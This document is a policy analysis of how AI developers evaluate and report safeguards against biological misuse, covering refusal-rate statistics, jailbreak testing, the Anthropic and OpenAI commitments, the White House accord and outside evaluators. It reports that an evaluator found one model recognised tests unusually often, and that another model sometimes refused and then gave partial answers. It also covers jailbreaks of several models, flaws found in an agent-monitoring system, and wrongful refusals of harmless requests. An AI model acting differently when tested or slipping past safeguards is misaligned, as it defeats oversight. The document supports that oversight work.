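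*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately and settled their differences with the third author. The companies had a chance to object.

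No report did well throughout. OpenAI fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-described test, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies had different gaps, so each could have improved a lot by copying the others. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one company. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion.

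Some of the gaps affected the conclusions readers would draw. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one right answer. That version was probably too easy to show progress. SecureBio later used the harder version, in which the model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

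All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a starting point and provide little evidence of how companies report in late 2026.

Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a dangerous ability could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests giving the public the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, would also get full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay with the developer and others who need to know, at least until someone has fixed them or a set period, such as a year, has passed.

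These tiers partly explain the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. The Forum keeps detailed elicitation methods out of the public tier, though it admits that many experts would publish them. It does recommend that companies publish a sample question with any hazardous details removed, but none of the three reports included one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when secrecy is justified, a company should show the details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

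### Standards for the safeguards themselves

STREAM mostly helps readers judge what a model can do. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has proposed the beginnings of an equivalent for safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests.
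2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model remains when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering a model, not once per model.
4. Specify how the safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a single capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
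6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other oversight where such a programme relaxes the restrictions on the model.

The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in frameworks with few levels, such as OpenAI's. Without a rule for what happens within a level, a company could use the same safeguards for a model that has just reached High and for one just short of Critical. The seventh recommendation would apply to a product such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5. An assessor would check whether the vetting and later monitoring make up for the missing real-time block.

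GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover safeguards in the model rather than access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine evidence on all the layers into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. These levels would be easy to compare, but a single grade could obscure a weak layer when several others are strong.

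The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, dated 19 October 2026, finds that developers have wide discretion over how they do this, which creates three problems for the regulator: results from different companies are hard to compare, evaluators pay less consistent attention to trusted access than to the standard product, and the regulator sees little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings.

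The report makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five of them. Developers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release, and report how well their safeguards perform and resist attack in tests. They should also report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. That link resembles what Panjabi wants from his triggers. It would also make broken promises easier to spot, because a company that has named its response in advance cannot redefine it after seeing the result. Some recommendations depend on new guidance from the EU's AI Office or changes to its voluntary code of practice.

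NTI's group is working on the more basic problem that two figures may not measure the same thing. One evaluator might test a model on its own and another might test the same model with search tools and a classifier, and a reader could mistake the difference in their results for a contradiction. The group plans a common template for recording the system, the procedure and the intended use of the result, but it will not certify models. It includes evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, who discuss only public information. That restriction probably makes it easier for the Chinese and American members to take part, but it also prevents the group from examining the unpublished tests, which outsiders know least about.

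Public scorecards offer a quicker comparison. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which found large differences in the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, also defines a minimal standard. To meet it, a company must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a chosen set of readily accessible jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks. Multiple frontier models fail. Failing means that a person with modest skill could probably get past the safeguards, but passing shows much less, because an expert would also try attacks that are harder to find.

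### What a 98% refusal rate means

When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it said the model had refused 98% of requests on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark that the test's designers thought could help someone develop a biological weapon, Fortune (2026) reported. Among competitors' models in the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 59.2%.

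The refusal rate depends first on which prompts are in the test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users, with 249 in the highest tier (catastrophic) and 149 in the middle tier (dual-use). If Meta used all 398, Muse Spark answered about eight of them and refused about ten more than Opus 4.6 did. Muse Spark refused only 96.8% of the catastrophic prompts if all eight it answered were in that tier, but 100% if all eight were dual-use. GovAI asks for a breakdown by risk category because an overall rate cannot distinguish these cases.

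A more important limit is that BioTIER tests only direct requests, so it doesn't measure well how a model handles people who disguise their purpose or keep trying. Meta also tested Muse Spark against an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns. The attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Opus 4.6. The 44.6% figure isn't directly comparable with the 98% refusal rate, because the attacks covered Meta's content rules in general, not biology in particular, and Meta ran them on the model itself but measured refusals on the full deployed system.

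A refusal rate is also hard to interpret without a rate of wrongful refusals. BioTIER includes 144 harmless prompts to measure this, but the scorecard in Meta's report gives only the refusal figure. The scorecard also lists a general test of harmless requests, on which Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and four times as many as Opus 4.6. Muse Spark's high refusal rate on BioTIER may therefore partly reflect general caution rather than an ability to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

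One company's figure also doesn't cover the other models an attacker could use, a problem that Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage". In Meta's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about two in five of the prompts.

### Zero breaks in 300 tries

If testers make 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the true break rate could still be about 1%, although such a result can look even more reassuring than a refusal rate. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the break rate is below about 1%.

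If no test attempt breaks the safeguards, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence. Testers would therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a break to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Even a small rate matters when attackers keep trying, since 100 independent tries with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success.

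One break in 300 would raise the upper limit only to about 1.6%. A company that reports one break may therefore have almost as good a safeguard as a competitor that reports none. If readers penalize companies for reporting breaks, companies will run fewer tests.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. They rarely are, because red-teamers often write many variations on a few ideas. If 300 prompts were variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only ten independent results. Ten failures are compatible with a break rate of up to 26%.

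An average rate can also fail to show whether any easy, reliable method exists, which is what matters to an attacker. A safeguard could stop 99.9% of randomly chosen attacks and still fail every time against the remaining one in a thousand. This is why Anthropic and FAR.AI look for universal jailbreaks. "No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" is more informative than "no breaks in 300 tries", provided the company also describes the testers' skill and tools and the reward for success.

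### What an assessor should ask for

The following table uses these points to list questions about each layer, with weak and strong answers. The weak answers could all be true without showing an assessor whether the layer works. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a company would share some of the strong answers only with a trusted assessor.

| Layer | Evidence to ask for | Weak answer | Strong answer |
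|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tests of the filtered model with refusals off, before and after retraining | The company filters out dangerous material | How much hazardous knowledge fell, how much harmless biology suffered, and what it costs to restore the knowledge |
| Refusals | Results on dangerous and harmless biology prompts | One overall refusal rate | Both rates on a shared test, by risk category, with the number of prompts and runs |
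| Classifiers | Red-team results on the version customers use | Testers found no universal jailbreak | The testers' hours, skill and budget, every serious break, how capable the model stayed, and false alarms on real traffic |
| Monitoring and bans | Trials in which staff plant a harmless imitation of misuse across several conversations | The total number of banned accounts | The share of planted cases found, the time to act, and how many banned users returned |
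| Customer vetting | Approval records and trial applications with false credentials | Only trusted organisations have access | The share of false applications caught, checks after approval, and what replaces any relaxed safeguard |
| Release thresholds | Thresholds with dates, test results and the record of the decision | The remaining risk is acceptable | A result named in advance that would have stopped the launch, the time allowed for review, and any objections |
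| Security of model weights | Results of a simulated theft, and a count of staff with access | The company has strong security controls | Which kind of attacker the test imitated, how far the testers got, and what the company fixed |
| Escalation | Case files and timed drills | Staff report serious concerns where appropriate | Named decision-makers, deadlines, and how often staff met them |

### Muse Spark's safety report

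Meta's April report answers the first of the three questions well. Meta says that without safeguards, Muse Spark probably reaches the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons in Meta's own framework. The report also lists Muse Spark's scores on ten chemical and biological tests beside those of competitors. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Muse Spark scored 49.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%. The scorecard includes no human scores, but experts in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues scored 22.2% on a test of the same name. A reader can reasonably conclude that the model knows enough to need strong safeguards.

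To assess refusals, Meta used a test that outsiders wrote and ran it on the system that the public uses, both of which are good practice. Muse Spark will very probably refuse a person who simply asks for dangerous biology. It is much less clear from Meta's summary how well the biological safeguards withstand a skilled attacker. On FORTRESS, an outside set of adversarial prompts that mixes weapons with political violence and other crimes, Muse Spark held up better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than Opus 4.6. An external red team also found "a handful of valid jailbreaks", and Meta fixed the majority before launch. Meta does not say in the summary whether any of the others concerned biology.

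Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test may refuse harmful requests more reliably than it would with a customer. Meta found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the launch decision. This is somewhat reassuring, though Meta did the analysis itself.

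For monitoring, Meta lists mechanisms to detect persistent misuse and track the long-term behaviour of possible attackers. The summary gives no detection rates, so this is a weak answer by the table's criteria. A strong answer would be hard to give without planted cases, because a company cannot count the attackers it has missed.

The public text offers partial evidence of whether Meta acts on its findings. Meta's framework allowed the launch only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta reports that it built and validated them first. It also describes the governance process behind the decision, as it does again in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. But a report that accompanies a launch always describes a case in which the company decided to go ahead, so it can't show what Meta would have done if the safeguards had failed their tests a week before the planned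 date.

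## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

A promise to hold back an unsafe model matters most when keeping it would cost the company money.

### The incentive problem

Every biological safeguard costs the company money. Classifiers use computing power that it could otherwise sell, refusals send biologists to competitors, and a delayed launch gives rivals time to win customers. But most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on people who had never dealt with the company.

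Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay to improve safeguards would cost a company $500 million and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the delay would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, twice what it costs. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than its own value, so the delay would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million. The company would be $450 million worse off, while most of the benefit would go to others.

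If nine in ten attackers would switch to a rival's unguarded model, the delay prevents only $100 million of harm, a fifth of the delay's cost. A company can therefore argue in good faith that stopping alone would achieve little. However, the company itself estimates how many would switch, and a high estimate gives it a reason to launch.

Some pressures also push companies to keep their commitments. A company whose model contributed to an outbreak would probably face lawsuits and emergency regulation. Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of Fable after the June export order also showed how expensive it can be to lose a government's confidence.

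### What companies have already paid for

Companies acted before anyone had proved the danger, which is the best evidence that their biological commitments hold. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology two months later. Active Site's laboratory trial later found that models of that period gave novices no clear benefit. The companies could have used this result to argue for cheaper safeguards, but Anthropic has kept paying for its classifiers and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

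Anthropic and OpenAI still launched the models in all these cases. They gave up computing power and lost customers, and Anthropic blocked biology on Fable 5 specifically to avoid a delay. That was a reasonable use of a safeguard, but it doesn't show what the company would do if no available safeguard were good enough.

In 2026, Anthropic held back a model because of a cyber risk, at first giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In early June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had added another 150 but still limited access to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks. Limiting the release is stronger evidence of restraint than adding another classifier, because a public release would have reached far more customers.

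GPT-5.6 had a limited first release, and Fable was withdrawn, reportedly over its cyber safeguards. Government pressure makes both events harder to interpret. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the president's June scheme as a voluntary review of models before release and links it to cyber risks.

A company's restraint over cyber risks is only weak evidence of how it would handle biological risks. Evidence about biological risks comes more slowly and is more ambiguous, so managers who want to launch a model can dispute it more easily.

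### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

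PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's summary of the 2024 version describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops this general promise. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

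An appendix on competitors still contains two promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

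A third promise applies if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises may have little effect on biological risk. For now, Anthropic counts a model as *highly capable* only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model could therefore cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons without triggering either promise to delay.

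Anthropic retained a separate commitment on biology. For models that could help people who have basic training make known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever competitors do. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from them, and continued searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic's later tests found high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design, so the minimum it committed to is weaker than the protection it has since achieved.

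Anthropic's commitment is weaker for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and it falls short of what the company recommends for the industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to harm.

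Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without regulators.

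By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached Version 3.4 (2026), which still has an appendix on competitors. Under Version 3.0, the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see that a promise has changed, but may get no chance to object beforehand.

### Clauses about competitors

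OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

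In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. These statements do not specify how much weaker a competitor's safeguards would have to be before Google DeepMind changed its own.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's sets a low minimum if that developer's safeguards are very weak. If the best-protected model costs $14,000 to break and the weakest costs $140, a gap like the one FAR.AI found, a company could let the cost of breaking its own model fall to $200 and still be more protective than the weakest. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a fall, but OpenAI decides whether a change meets that condition.

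These clauses reflect a real limit on what one company can achieve, since attackers can switch models. But a competitor's model may be worse at biology or harder to obtain, so a company should have to show that attackers would gain about as much by switching before it relies on such a clause. Otherwise, one careless release could give every other developer an excuse to weaken its safeguards.

### Companies that publish less

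Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about their biological safeguards, so most of the known examples of kept and weakened promises come from them. A developer that has made no specific promises has none to break, so a ranking based only on broken promises would favour the least open companies.

Google DeepMind met the fewest reporting criteria in the comparison by Reed and colleagues. FAR.AI jailbroke two of the four models it tested, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Four models are too few to show that companies that publish more have better safeguards, but the tests do show that outsiders can check a public model's safeguards even if its developer says little about them.

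Even Meta's much more detailed report on Muse Spark gave no detection rates in its summary, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if the company later spent less on monitoring.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

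1. Internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and ensures that the company deals with any problems.

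The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. The accord applies the internal controls to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The signatories also say it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

Panjabi objects that the companies still decide most of what the accord means in practice. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore report that their controls work after testing very different things.

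The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and outside review of their work. Her firm sells AI audits and could gain from such rules, but the gaps she describes are real.

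Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favourably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Shared standards could ease the incentive problem, since a company loses less by adding a safeguard if its competitors add it too.

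The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on such standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. They report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies may therefore find it hardest to agree on a joint delay, the most expensive measure.

Most of the activity since September has been organisational. In October, the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had told AI companies to report incidents.

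On 3 December, the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
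| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the plan for internal controls must cover both biological security and cybersecurity. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

The deadlines require each company to hire an auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor could use that month to influence the standards, or could end up approving controls that the company defined after choosing the auditor. The commitment on the board is even weaker, since a company that "will aim" to hold a meeting by January can miss the date without breaking the commitment. The deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety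 Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

### Whether flexible promises are more honest

Companies reply that it is more honest to make a flexible promise they will keep than a rigid one they would abandon under pressure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's changes, thinks the earlier approach of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. An Anthropic board member wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reports.

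This defence has some merit. If a company promises to meet a standard that nobody yet knows how to meet, staff may feel pressure to claim success on thin evidence so that a launch can go ahead. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If this comparison with competitors is a major reason for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that supports the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve other reports themselves. This procedure could expose a difficult decision that a rigid rule might have encouraged people to hide.

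People value a firm commitment because it limits what a company can do after its interests change. A critic such as thezvi can fairly ask whether Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and added an exception for a reckless competitor, much as OpenAI did. Instead, it gave up the general pledge before the situation it feared had arisen.

The case for flexible commitments is strongest for safeguards that no company knows how to build, or that work only if everyone adopts them. It is weaker for biology classifiers and customer vetting, which a company can pay for whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference, since it dropped the general pledge to pause but kept a minimum for biological protections.

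### What outsiders can check

Promises to publish something or to act by a fixed date are the easiest for outsiders to check, while promises that depend on a company's judgement of risk are much harder.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Whether the report appears and what has changed since the last one | Whether the redacted evidence supports its conclusions |
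| Anthropic will keep its biology classifiers at least as robust as the first version | How well its public models resist attack | How well the safeguards work for customers with special access |
| Anthropic will delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead | A delay, if the company announces one | What the unreleased model can do and how large the lead is |
| OpenAI will announce any reduction in safeguards that it makes because of a competitor | The announcement | That it has made no unannounced reductions |
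| Signatories of the accord will hire an external auditor by 31 December | Whether each company names one | What the auditor may examine and whether it can publish bad news |

Anthropic's safety roadmap is its public plan for improving safeguards. The company calls the roadmap's goals public targets, "not hard commitments", and will grade its own progress. Readers can compare old and new versions to see whether it has lowered a goal, but they may not be able to tell whether it did so because the goal was mistaken or expensive. Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

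The promise not to release a dangerous model is the hardest to verify. Outsiders may never learn that a company kept its word by quietly dropping such a model, and if managers overrule a warning and release it, customers see an ordinary launch. A company could make its restraint easier to judge by publishing its decisions not to release models alongside its launch reports, including what it found and what it gave up.

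## What external verification adds and where it falls short

Anyone can buy access to a public model and attack its safeguards, as FAR.AI did to compare four companies. Other claims about biological safety concern what happens inside a company, and outsiders can verify them only if the company grants access or the law requires it. Four of these claims matter most.

- *The tested model is the one customers use.* NTI (2026) counts a model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards as part of the system under test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word. Someone with access to both versions could compare the files directly.
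- *The classifiers cover every product and every customer with special access.* An outsider can test the public app but can't log in as an approved laboratory. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which runs without real-time blocking, OpenAI reports only that its own Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards.
- *Staff follow up the cases that monitoring flags.* Only the case files show this, and they contain customers' conversations.
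- *The company publishes its bad results.* Readers don't notice the absence of a test they have never heard of. Someone has to see the full list of tests that staff ran and compare it with the published report.

An auditor could check the third claim in ten hours by reading a random sample of 60 closed cases at ten minutes each. If staff had mishandled 5% of all closed cases, the sample would include at least one of those cases about 95% of the time. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a company that chose the cases could leave out the embarrassing ones.

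### Evaluators that companies invite

Companies ask specialist organisations to test some new models. The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for this testing: confirming the company's own findings, adding independent methods and supplying expertise. Its guidance applies "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to seek outside testing.

SecureBio does this work for biology. It follows AEF-1, a standard it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio says that, under this standard, it chooses its own methods, controls its conclusions and says in its public report if it had too little access. It sometimes charges companies for its costs and sometimes works unpaid, and it discloses which, but no payment may depend on the result. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential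 business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it looks bad.

SecureBio also guards against models that have learned its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the questions it shares. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. Companies receive only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. SecureBio is itself the source for this description of its practices, and AEF-1 is voluntary.

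SecureBio's separate report on GPT-5.5 shows how an independent publication can reveal the limits of a test. SecureBio had two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models by hand. SecureBio states that it did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and is uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. Without these details, someone who knew only that SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 might have assumed that it had tested jailbreak resistance and was confident in the safeguards.

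The testers also noticed that the model sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer. An automated count could record such a response as a successful refusal. Outside specialists can find faults like this that may not show up in a company's headline figure.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the biological safeguards themselves, but only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. The model answered 99% of harmless prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio published this unflattering result in the same post that thanked OpenAI for the opportunity. The result would have been more useful before that release.

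### Government testers

UK AISI prioritizes the misuse of chemical and biological capabilities in its testing, and it attacks biological safeguards directly. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the biological capabilities of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card lists that evaluation alongside SecureBio's. CAISI's evaluation tested what the model can do, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

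Unlike a non-profit organisation, government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons programmes and don't rely on the company for income. But they still need the company to give them access, because the UK institute has no legal power to demand a model and American testing has relied mainly on agreements with developers. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give designated US agencies earlier access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards, with help from its staff. If Anthropic keeps this promise for biology, officials could find a weak classifier before launch.

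### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model for a week can't see how staff handled a warning two months earlier, but *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company for longer, might. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring them into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

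Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

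Ten days later, Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

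These are the strongest terms of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing, and they do not yet apply to biology. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule against letting developers hide bad results, because a company could hide them by withholding approval, without redacting anything. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. METR's published reviews of the same report, listed on its website, cover misaligned models and automated AI research.

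Even METR, the evaluator with the most access, is not allowed to see customer data. It therefore couldn't draw the sample of 60 case files or check whether staff follow up biological alerts. Anthropic has a legitimate duty to protect its customers' privacy, which it could meet by removing names and account details from the sampled cases or by letting the auditor read them on a secured computer from which no data can be copied.

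A pilot at OpenAI shows that outside evaluators can find faults when given inside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The pilot did not concern biology, but a similar one could test whether a company's misuse monitors detect a planted biological case.

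### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the furthest-reaching duties. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but in some circumstances it lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

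The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and to use independent evaluators. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified. However, the Code sets no standard biological attack that safeguards must withstand, which is part of the discretion that GovAI criticises.

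California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines to include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which gives companies a reason to be truthful. However, the law doesn't require anyone to test biological safeguards.

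New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires companies to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. Neither bill prescribed a specific biological test. According to SecureBio, Virginia is studying a related idea, in which developers would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

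| Form of checking | Access | What happens on biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, before or soon after release | Test versions, for about a week in the case of GPT-5.5 | Tests of refusals, with little systematic jailbreaking |
| UK AISI | Models and safeguards that companies provide | Direct attacks by experts |
| US CAISI | Models that companies provide | A test of biological ability for GPT-5.5 |
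| METR inside Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data | Published reviews cover other risks |
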